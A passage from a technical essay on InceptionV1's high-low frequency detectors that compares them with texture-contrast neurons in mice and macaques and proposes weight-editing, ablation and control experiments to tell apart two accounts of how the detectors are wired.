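Even if InceptionV1 had the same asymmetry, that wouldn't show that mouse neurons compute texture contrast the way it does, because the wiring in either account could produce a two-part receptive field.

Ding and colleagues have some evidence about wiring from MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with an electron-microscope map of their connections. They analysed 19 sending neurons, comparing 706 connected pairs with 18,162 pairs whose fibres passed within 5 micrometres of each other without connecting.

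Each neuron's tolerance score measures how different its varied images were, on a scale where an ideal simple cell gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending neuron in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in comparison pairs. The preprint gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference, but the published version gives 0.04 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Receiving neurons also had about the same average score as nearby neurons that the sending neurons didn't connect to. The evidence that tolerance builds up from one neuron to the next is therefore modest.

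The score also measures a different kind of invariance from the one in the invariant-to-equivariant account. It measures how much the images that excite a neuron can vary, not whether the neuron's inputs have a preferred side. The analysis doesn't determine which inputs supply the variable part and which supply the fixed part. Ding and colleagues expect that a more complete map will let researchers test how several inputs jointly shape a two-part neuron.

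Hallum and Movshon's recordings from macaques suggest another possible arrangement, in which texture on one side excites a neuron and texture on the other suppresses it. The neuron could then be selective on one side and respond mainly when fine detail is absent from the other. Ding and colleagues mapped each neuron's central receptive field with small dots to test whether ordinary suppression from the surroundings explains the mouse result. Neither part had a consistent position relative to this central region, which argues against a simple centre-surround explanation but doesn't rule out suppression that is stronger on one side.

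The recordings of blur-preferring neurons in macaque V4 don't help here, because they used shapes blurred as a whole.

### Do mice use texture boundaries to find objects?

A preference for boundaries could help a mouse separate an object from its background, but the neurons' responses don't show that the mouse uses them this way. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, tested this ability in mice by having them touch whichever side of a screen contained a square figure. The pattern inside the figure moved in the opposite direction to the background, so motion alone could reveal the figure.

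The mice reached 88% correct after 7 days when the gratings were at right angles to each other, and 77% after 9 days when the gratings had the same orientation but different phases. When both regions contained naturalistic noise, the mice reached only about 71% after 13 days. Two macaques exceeded 90% in all three conditions during their first session.

A slower training schedule seemed to help at first, as three of four mice learned the noise version. But their accuracy fell to 60% on new noise patterns, while it stayed at 87% when Luongo and colleagues removed the motion from the familiar patterns. The mice had memorized which pattern went with which side. Recordings from V1 and two other visual areas were consistent with this. Luongo and colleagues could work out the figure's location from neural activity when the patterns differed in orientation or phase, but not when they were naturalistic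 textures.

These results are consistent with the findings on two-part neurons. In the noise condition, the figure and background had the same mix of spatial frequencies, so there was no frequency contrast to detect. The mice did well with crossed gratings, and many two-part neurons prefer an orientation difference. But the results weaken the case that these neurons give a mouse a general ability to pick out objects. The neurons depend on particular textures, since replacing a neuron's texture with another neuron's reduced its response to 74%.

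Some macaque neurons come closer to such an ability. Luongo and colleagues describe earlier recordings from V2 and V4 in which neurons responded to the edge of a figure and were sensitive to which side the figure was on, even when only motion revealed the edge. A high-low frequency detector is more like the mouse neurons than the macaque neurons, because its preferred side depends on where the finer texture lies.

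### Testing an artificial unit for the asymmetry

The test would be simpler on a network than on a mouse, because researchers can measure the unit's response to any image directly. They don't need a predictive model, and they don't have to deal with recording noise or eye movements.

They could start with an image that strongly excites a high-low frequency detector such as mixed3a 110, and shift the pattern on each side separately while keeping the boundary in place. Let $r(p,q)$ be the response when the fine pattern has phase $p$ and the coarse pattern has phase $q$, and let $p^*$ and $q^*$ be the best phases. The tolerance of each side is then

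$$
\tau_{\text{fine}}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_p\,r(p,q^*)}{r(p^*,q^*)},\qquad
\tau_{\text{coarse}}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_q\,r(p^*,q)}{r(p^*,q^*)}.
$$

A value of 1 means position doesn't matter. A unit like the mouse neurons would have a high value on the fine side and a lower one on the coarse side, while a unit with equal tolerance would have similar values on both. Shifting both patterns at once would show whether the two sides interact.

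The shifts should cover a full cycle of each pattern, because a 3-pixel shift changes fine stripes much more than coarse ones. Each side of the 43-pixel receptive field is only about 20 pixels wide, so the coarse pattern should repeat at least every 20 pixels. Otherwise, each shift would also change that side's average brightness. Fading both patterns to grey near the boundary would prevent the shifts from creating new edges there.

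Cosine waves may not represent a unit's preferred textures well. A second version of the test could follow Ding and colleagues more closely by optimizing a texture for each side of the receptive field and presenting random crops of it. The comparison with mouse neurons would then use the same kind of image in both systems.

If a detector did show the asymmetry, its inputs could help explain it. One large image of a uniform coarse texture tests many phases at once. If the texture repeats every 22 pixels, a row of conv2d2's response map samples 11 phases. If the LF factor's response rises and falls along the row while the HF factor's response to fine texture stays flat, the difference in tolerance already exists in conv2d2. If both are flat, the difference must arise in a later layer.

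## Which experiments would tell the accounts apart?

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports what the detectors respond to and what their weights look like, but not what happens when someone changes those weights. Changing them would better distinguish the accounts, because some edits should reverse a detector's preferred side if the invariant-to-equivariant account is right, but not if the equivariant-to-equivariant account is.

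Many of the methods, including two-sided artificial images, weight factorization and hand-built circuits, come from published studies. The crossed images, weight edits and controls below are proposals, and their predicted results come from simple models, not measurements.

Anyone who runs these experiments should first check their copy of the network. Gorton found that small errors in a normalization layer of a PyTorch version of InceptionV1 significantly changed the model's behaviour.

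### Images that cross fine and coarse texture

A unit that responds to fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right might be comparing the two sides, or it might just respond to fine texture on the left. To find out, we need all four combinations. Let $r_{HL}$ be the response with high spatial frequency on the left and low on the right, and name the other three in the same way. Then

$$
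P=r_{HL}-r_{LH},\qquad T=r_{HH}-r_{LL},\qquad B=\frac{r_{HL}+r_{LH}}{2}-\frac{r_{HH}+r_{LL}}{2}.
$$

$P$ is the side preference. $T$ is the preference for fine texture over coarse when both sides match, and $B$ is the extra response to a boundary of either polarity. The responses in the table are invented.

| Unit | $r_{HL}$ | $r_{LH}$ | $r_{HH}$ | $r_{LL}$ | $P$ | $T$ | $B$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
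| Fine-left contrast detector | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary detector without polarity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Detector of fine texture on the left only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Detector of fine texture anywhere | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-texture detector with a weak side preference | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row is what we would expect from conv2d2 181 if it mainly responds to fine texture.

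These responses are totals before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the contrast detector's responses would be 4, 0, 0 and 0, and $B$ would rise from 0 to 2, making it look as if the unit also responded to boundaries in general. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1's curve units, also recommends looking at totals before the ReLU, because they show how close an inactive unit is to responding.

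#### Matching brightness and contrast

The two textures should have the same average brightness and the same contrast energy, which is the sum of squared deviations from that average. Crossed cosine waves make this easy. Relative to mid-grey, let the texture be

$$
I(x,y)=A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}+\phi\right)+A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi y}{\lambda}+\psi\right).
$$

Over whole cycles, a texture has mean 0 and mean square $A^2$ at any wavelength $\lambda$. Two textures with the same amplitude $A$ therefore match on both measures if they cover equal areas. Wavelengths of 20 and 5 pixels would fit a high-low frequency detector, where each side is about 20 pixels wide. Wavelengths of 9 and 3 pixels would be more suitable for a conv2d2 unit.

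Textures with equal pixel energy can still produce unequal responses in the network's filters, so a useful extra image has the same fine texture on both sides but half the amplitude on one. If a detector responds as strongly to this image as to one whose two sides differ in frequency, it may be comparing the strength of the texture instead of its fineness.

Swapping light and dark in an image tests whether a unit is responding to a plain brightness edge. The swap keeps every frequency and the contrast energy but reverses any brightness difference between the two sides. Half the difference between a unit's responses to the original and swapped images measures how much its response depends on where the light and dark areas lie. The control is needed because AlexNet's unit 041 may respond to a change in brightness as well as a change in blur. Averaging over several phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ should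 also cancel a linear edge detector's response.

#### Equal frequency, different orientation

A unit may respond to any change of texture, not just a change of frequency. One test uses images with stripes tilted at +45 degrees on one side of a vertical boundary and −45 degrees on the other, with equal wavelengths and amplitudes. Both sets of stripes meet the boundary at the same angle, so neither is closer to parallel with it. The test also needs images with the same stripes on both sides for comparison.

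| Image | Frequency-contrast unit | General texture-contrast unit | Brightness-edge unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine against coarse, averaged over phases | Responds | Responds | Little or no response |
| +45° stripes against −45° stripes | Little or no response | Responds | Little or no response |
| Light grey against dark grey | Little or no response | Little or no response | Responds |
| Fine against coarse, light and dark swapped | Same response | Same response | Response changes sign |

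These tests should start with conv2d2 181, because the missing stripe in its weights to mixed3a 70 is informative only if both units prefer the same frequency contrast.

A unit that responds more weakly to the reversed boundary could still have a side preference. *Curve Detectors* found that curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b respond to only one range of directions. A texture-contrast unit in conv2d2 might have a similar secondary response.

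*Curve Detectors* also reported that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations, with the same fragility as early as conv2d1. A single image could therefore give a misleading result even if its brightness and contrast match perfectly, so each texture pair needs many versions with slightly different phases, angles and boundary positions.

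Photographs are a useful check on the artificial images. In *Curve Detectors*, one author sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the curve detector under study had responded to them. The same method could test whether moderate responses from a high-low frequency detector also come from frequency boundaries. The labels could be fine-left, fine-right, no frequency boundary and unclear.

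### Editing a detector's weights

Researchers can't edit the expanded weights directly, but they can edit the detector's own 3×3 grids, which act on the 96 bottleneck channels. If $y_k$ is the output of bottleneck channel $k$ after its ReLU, the detector's total is

$$
z_o=u_o+\sum_{k=1}^{96}\sum_{a,b}V_{o,k}(a,b)\,y_k(a,b).
$$

Changing $V_{o,k}$ affects only detector $o$. The total is also linear in these weights, so the test doesn't have to ignore any ReLU.

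The most informative edit is to mirror every grid across the detector's preferred boundary. Mirroring reverses the sign of a step, so a detector built from steps should switch its preferred side. It leaves a stripe along the boundary unchanged, so a detector that copies an earlier contrast should keep its preferred side.

A detector that uses both routes should fall somewhere in between. Let $P$ be its side preference before the edit and $P^{m}$ the preference afterwards. Splitting the grids into parts that do and don't change sign gives

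$$
P_{\text{placement}}=\frac{P-P^{m}}{2},\qquad
P_{\text{inputs}}=\frac{P+P^{m}}{2}.
$$

If $P$ is 10 and $P^m$ is −8, 9 units of the preference come from weights that treat the two sides differently, and 1 comes from input channels that already distinguish the two boundaries. If every input channel only measured texture and the two test images were exact mirror images, $P_{\text{inputs}}$ would be 0.

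This split has two sources of error. A contrast channel whose response lies slightly to one side of the boundary adds to $P_{\text{placement}}$, although it has its own side preference. Layers with a stride may sample the two images at slightly different points, so the test should average over small shifts. A 3×3 grid can be mirrored exactly only across vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines, so detectors near those angles are the best candidates.

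Another test is to replace each weight in a grid with the grid's spatial mean. The mean of an ideal step is zero, so this edit should eliminate both the response and the side preference. For the example stripe, the original weights along the boundary add up to 4. After averaging, each weight is $4/9$, so the three active positions give $4/3$, a third of the original response, but the preferred side stays the same.

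Shuffling the positions has a similar effect on average, because the mean of all possible rearrangements is the averaged grid. But each individual shuffle keeps the same positive and negative weights, so it tests whether their arrangement matters or just their values. Each shuffle should rearrange all 96 grids in the same way, to preserve how the channels combine at each position.

#### Removing a factor or a single connection

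Removing the HF factor or conv2d2 181 requires a different method, because the bottleneck mixes the conv2d2 channels. Researchers can compute the bottleneck twice for the same image, once normally and once with the chosen channels changed. They then send the changed output only to the detector under test, so every other unit in mixed3a still receives the normal input.

Replacing a channel's activation with its average response to photographs is a better starting point than setting it to zero, which might push the bottleneck into an unusual state. For a factor, the edit should cover every channel with a substantial loading, not just the five that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* displays.

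| Edit | Invariant-to-equivariant prediction | Equivariant-to-equivariant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each grid by its spatial mean | Response near baseline, no side preference | Weaker response, same preferred side |
| Shuffle positions | Strength varies, preferred side depends on the shuffle | Usually weaker, same preferred side |
| Mirror across the preferred boundary | Similar strength, opposite preferred side | Little change in strength or side |
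| Remove the HF or LF factor | About half the strength, same preferred side | Little change if separate contrast channels supply the preference |
| Remove only conv2d2 181 from mixed3a 70 | Small loss of strength, much like removing a similar fine-texture channel | Larger loss of side preference if this unit supplies much of the contrast |

The last row is hard to interpret alone because removing conv2d2 181 takes away its responses to both fine texture and contrast, and the absence of either could cause the loss. A more precise edit removes only the unit's preference between the two polarities.

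This edit averages two of conv2d2 181's maps, one for an image and one for its mirror image, after flipping the second map to line up with the first. With the response values from the earlier example, a fine-left boundary gives (4, 3, 0) across the three columns, and the flipped map from the reverse boundary is (4, 2, 0). Their average, (4, 2.5, 0), still shows where the fine texture is but no longer depends on which polarity the unit prefers.

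Grid B in that example combined a step with a weak stripe, and had (6, 3, −6) in each row. The edit reduces this connection's contribution to the detector's side preference from 153 to 144. If the unit's boundary responses were 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 2, the contribution would fall from 189 to 144. The size of the drop measures how much the next layer gains from the unit's layout, which we can't determine from the slight positive bias in the published grid.

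#### Restoring the response

Removing one channel may have little effect because other channels carry the same information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how researchers find circuits, describes a complementary test. Researchers can copy a component's activity from a normal run into one with altered input and check whether the original behaviour returns.

Researchers could show a detector its non-preferred boundary and replace the HF channels' maps with those from its preferred boundary. If the two factors contribute equally, the detector's total should move about halfway towards its preferred value. Copying the LF channels' maps as well should complete the change. On the equivariant-to-equivariant account, copying the separate contrast channels should have the larger effect. Copying only conv2d2 181 would show how much of the change that one unit can produce.

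### Random and retrained networks

Some units in any large layer will seem to prefer one side of a texture boundary. To measure how often this happens by chance, researchers should repeat the experiment on an untrained InceptionV1, using the same images, the same edits, and the same method of selecting the fifteen best units. The selection step matters because the best fifteen of 256 random units will look more selective than a typical random unit.

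The factorization also needs a baseline. If the entries of its 54-by-192 table were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the best two-factor fit would account for only about 8% of their summed squares. A much better fit in the trained network would therefore be evidence of shared structure, but it wouldn't show that this structure is a contrast between fine and coarse texture.

A more specific control keeps one detector's trained weights but randomly shuffles which conv2d2 map feeds each of its input channels. The detector still has step-shaped weights, but the maps that respond to fine texture no longer consistently feed the weights meant for fine texture. If the match between frequency and sign is essential, the side preference should mostly disappear.

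Retraining the network from several random starting points tests whether the result depends on one set of weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* already found similar units and factors in other architectures, but comparing copies of the same architecture makes it easier to repeat each edit. Unit numbers won't match between copies, so researchers have to pair units by their responses to the same images. They should choose the counterparts of conv2d2 181 before inspecting the outgoing weights, since selecting units whose outgoing weights have steps would guarantee the result.

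Another version of the network could replace the bottleneck with a direct 3×3 convolution from conv2d2. More stripes in that version would suggest that the bottleneck encourages detectors to share texture channels.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the main ideas behind InceptionV1's curve detector circuit and tested them by using them to write a new set of weights by hand. They then showed the trained and hand-built networks artificial curves with different radii and orientations. The hand-built units' responses approximated those of the trained curve detectors.

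*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) interprets the close match as evidence that the explanation accurately describes how the trained circuit is organized. The match shows that the proposed steps are enough to produce similar responses, but it is weaker evidence that the trained network uses those steps, because different circuits can produce the same responses.

A useful reconstruction for texture contrast would therefore include two circuits, one with steps and one with stripes. If both matched the trained detectors on ordinary two-sided images, the next task would be to find images to which the two circuits respond differently.

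One such image could have a grey gap between the textures. The step circuit compares the outer columns, so it should still respond if enough texture remains on each side. The stripe circuit relies on contrast near the centre, so its response should fall more. That response might not disappear, because the edge between fine texture and grey is also a contrast. Running both hand-built circuits on images with gaps of different widths would give precise predictions, which could then be tested on the trained detectors.

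The comparison should also include photographs that weren't used to build the circuits. Researchers could then replace all fifteen trained detectors with hand-built ones and measure both the responses of mixed3b's boundary detectors and the accuracy of the whole network. If accuracy hardly changes, they should also remove the detectors, since accuracy on that test may barely depend on them.

### Why optimized images and weight factors can mislead

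Optimized images are part of the evidence for what conv2d2 units detect, so misleading images could affect how the weights are interpreted. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images can mislead. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized. With this circuit, they could make the final layer's optimized images show whatever they chose, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

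In another network, ResNet-50, they added units that were inactive on photographs but responded to the much stronger activity that optimization produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical optimized images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody has suggested that InceptionV1's texture units contain such a trick. But Geirhos and colleagues also compared photographs with optimized images in the unmodified network. In the first two thirds of its layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to that class's optimized images as they were to photographs of other classes. The optimized images were made for units in the final layer, so this result doesn't show that those for early units have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

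A version of their check could compare the conv2d2 activity produced by a detector's optimized images with the activity produced by photographs that strongly excite it. If both activate the same fine channels on one side and the same coarse channels on the other, the optimized images are a better guide to how the detector works on photographs.

The HF and LF factors can mislead for a different reason. Write the factorization as $K\approx SH$, where $S$ contains the spatial factors and $H$ the channel factors. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

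$$
SH=(SQ^{-1})(QH).
$$

If $QH$ has no negative entries, it satisfies the rule for one-sided NMF and fits the weights equally well.

In the earlier three-channel example, the HF factor (2, 1, 0) and the LF factor (0, 0, 1) had spatial weights of 1 and −1 at one position, which gives convolutional weights of (2, 1, −1). If we add half of the LF factor to the HF factor, the HF factor becomes (2, 1, 0.5). Changing the spatial weights to 1 and −1.5 still gives (2, 1, −1). The supposed HF factor now includes a coarse channel, although the convolutional weights haven't changed.

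Splitting the weights into positive and negative parts adds restrictions that can remove this freedom, as they would in this example. Researchers should still repeat the factorization from different starting points and with different numbers of factors. They could also fit the channel factors to the six published detectors and test them on the other nine. If the factors predicted those nine detectors' weights well, the grouping would be less likely to be an accident of the fit.

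*Visualizing Weights* also notes that a factor can combine several kinds of feature and doesn't correspond to a unit with its own ReLU. One factor for a boundary detector, for example, combines high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. A clean factorization is therefore a good way to choose which channels to edit, but the edit is still needed to show that they matter.

### Units that carry several features

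Networks may represent more features than they have units by using a combination of units for each feature, which is called superposition. If conv2d2 181 takes part in several features, an experiment that treats it as one detector will mix those features' effects.

Gorton's 2024 study was an early attempt to separate such features in InceptionV1. Its sparse autoencoders allowed for 768 features in conv2d2, four times the number of units, and 1,024 in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, eight times the number of units. That branch contains the high-low frequency detectors, so the two sets of features could support a feature-by-feature version of the weight tests.

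The features depend partly on the training settings. Gorton split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into two features that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. Increasing the penalty for using many features weakened the combined feature and strengthened the other two. An apparent texture-contrast feature in conv2d2 would therefore need to still appear after a similar change of settings.

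*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that groups several directions of activity into a block. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may use a different feature for each range of curve orientations, while a single block can represent all of them, and the pattern of activity inside it indicates the orientation.

In InceptionV1, one such block stayed active for curves in every direction. Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees and separated the block's activity into waves. A wave with one cycle per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, and waves with two and three cycles for another 18% and 12%. The two-cycle wave repeats every half turn, so it represents a curve's angle without distinguishing opposite directions.

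The same analysis would work for texture contrast. A one-cycle wave in conv2d2 as a texture boundary rotates would show that the layer represents polarity, while a two-cycle wave would show that it represents only the boundary's angle. Without a reliable one-cycle wave, conv2d2 couldn't supply the full family of contrasts that the equivariant-to-equivariant account needs.

Finding one wouldn't show that mixed3a uses it. Let $m_c(\theta)$ be the block's contribution to conv2d2 channel $c$ when the boundary has direction $\theta$. The expanded weights at the centre of detector $o$'s grid combine these contributions into

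$$
w_o(\theta)=\sum_c K_{o,c}(0,0)\,m_c(\theta).
$$

For the stripe pattern, $w_o$ should be highest at the detector's preferred direction and lowest at the opposite one. For an ideal step, the centre weights are zero and $w_o$ does not vary with direction. This calculation ignores the bottleneck's ReLU, so the result should be confirmed with an activation edit.

Block methods assume that the data is a sum of low-dimensional shapes. Fel and colleagues tested three such methods on artificial data with exactly this structure, and the methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Their InceptionV1 analysis concerns curve detectors, so it doesn't establish that texture contrast forms a similar block.

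### Weights that may be interference

Even if the features are correct, a large weight may be an interference weight, an unwanted side effect of features sharing units. Olah and colleagues studied these weights in 2025 using very small artificial models.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a model from different random starts and compared the weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy didn't predict those in the other. Retrained versions of InceptionV1 could therefore also help identify interference, since a step from a texture-contrast unit that appears in every copy is less likely to be interference than one that appears only once. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, and they also found that interference can become more regular as training continues.

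Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested the idea in a trained one-layer transformer. They measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's outputs) and its helpfulness (how much the model's error rises when they remove it). A harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The largest direct weight for the text fragment "IN" predicted "utions" as the next fragment, although that combination never occurs in the training text. This weight was harmful but had little effect on the outputs. Across the model, removing the least effective 70% of weights barely increased the error, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked far less well.

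Researchers could make the same measurements in InceptionV1 by removing a connection, recording how much the outputs change, and testing whether classification gets better or worse. The expanded weights also pass through a narrower layer, as they do in the transformer, but they are compressed much less. The transformer has about 2.9 million parameters and 331 million expanded weights, while in mixed3a's 3×3 branch, 129,024 stored weights produce 221,184 expanded ones.

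The language-model results don't show how common interference is in a convolutional network. InceptionV1's bottleneck has a ReLU, while the direct path in the "IN" example is linear. A convolutional weight also acts at many positions in the same image, so it could help at an object's edge and do harm in the background. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that 90% of the weights in some vision models can be removed with retraining, but this doesn't show that those weights were interference.

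The direct test is to remove the connection from conv2d2 181 to mixed3a 70 and measure how classification error changes over a large set of photographs. The effect of removing one connection may be too small to detect, so the same test should cover the unit's connections to all fifteen high-low frequency detectors. Averaging the unit's maps for mirrored images would then show whether any benefit comes from its spatial layout or only from its response to fine texture.
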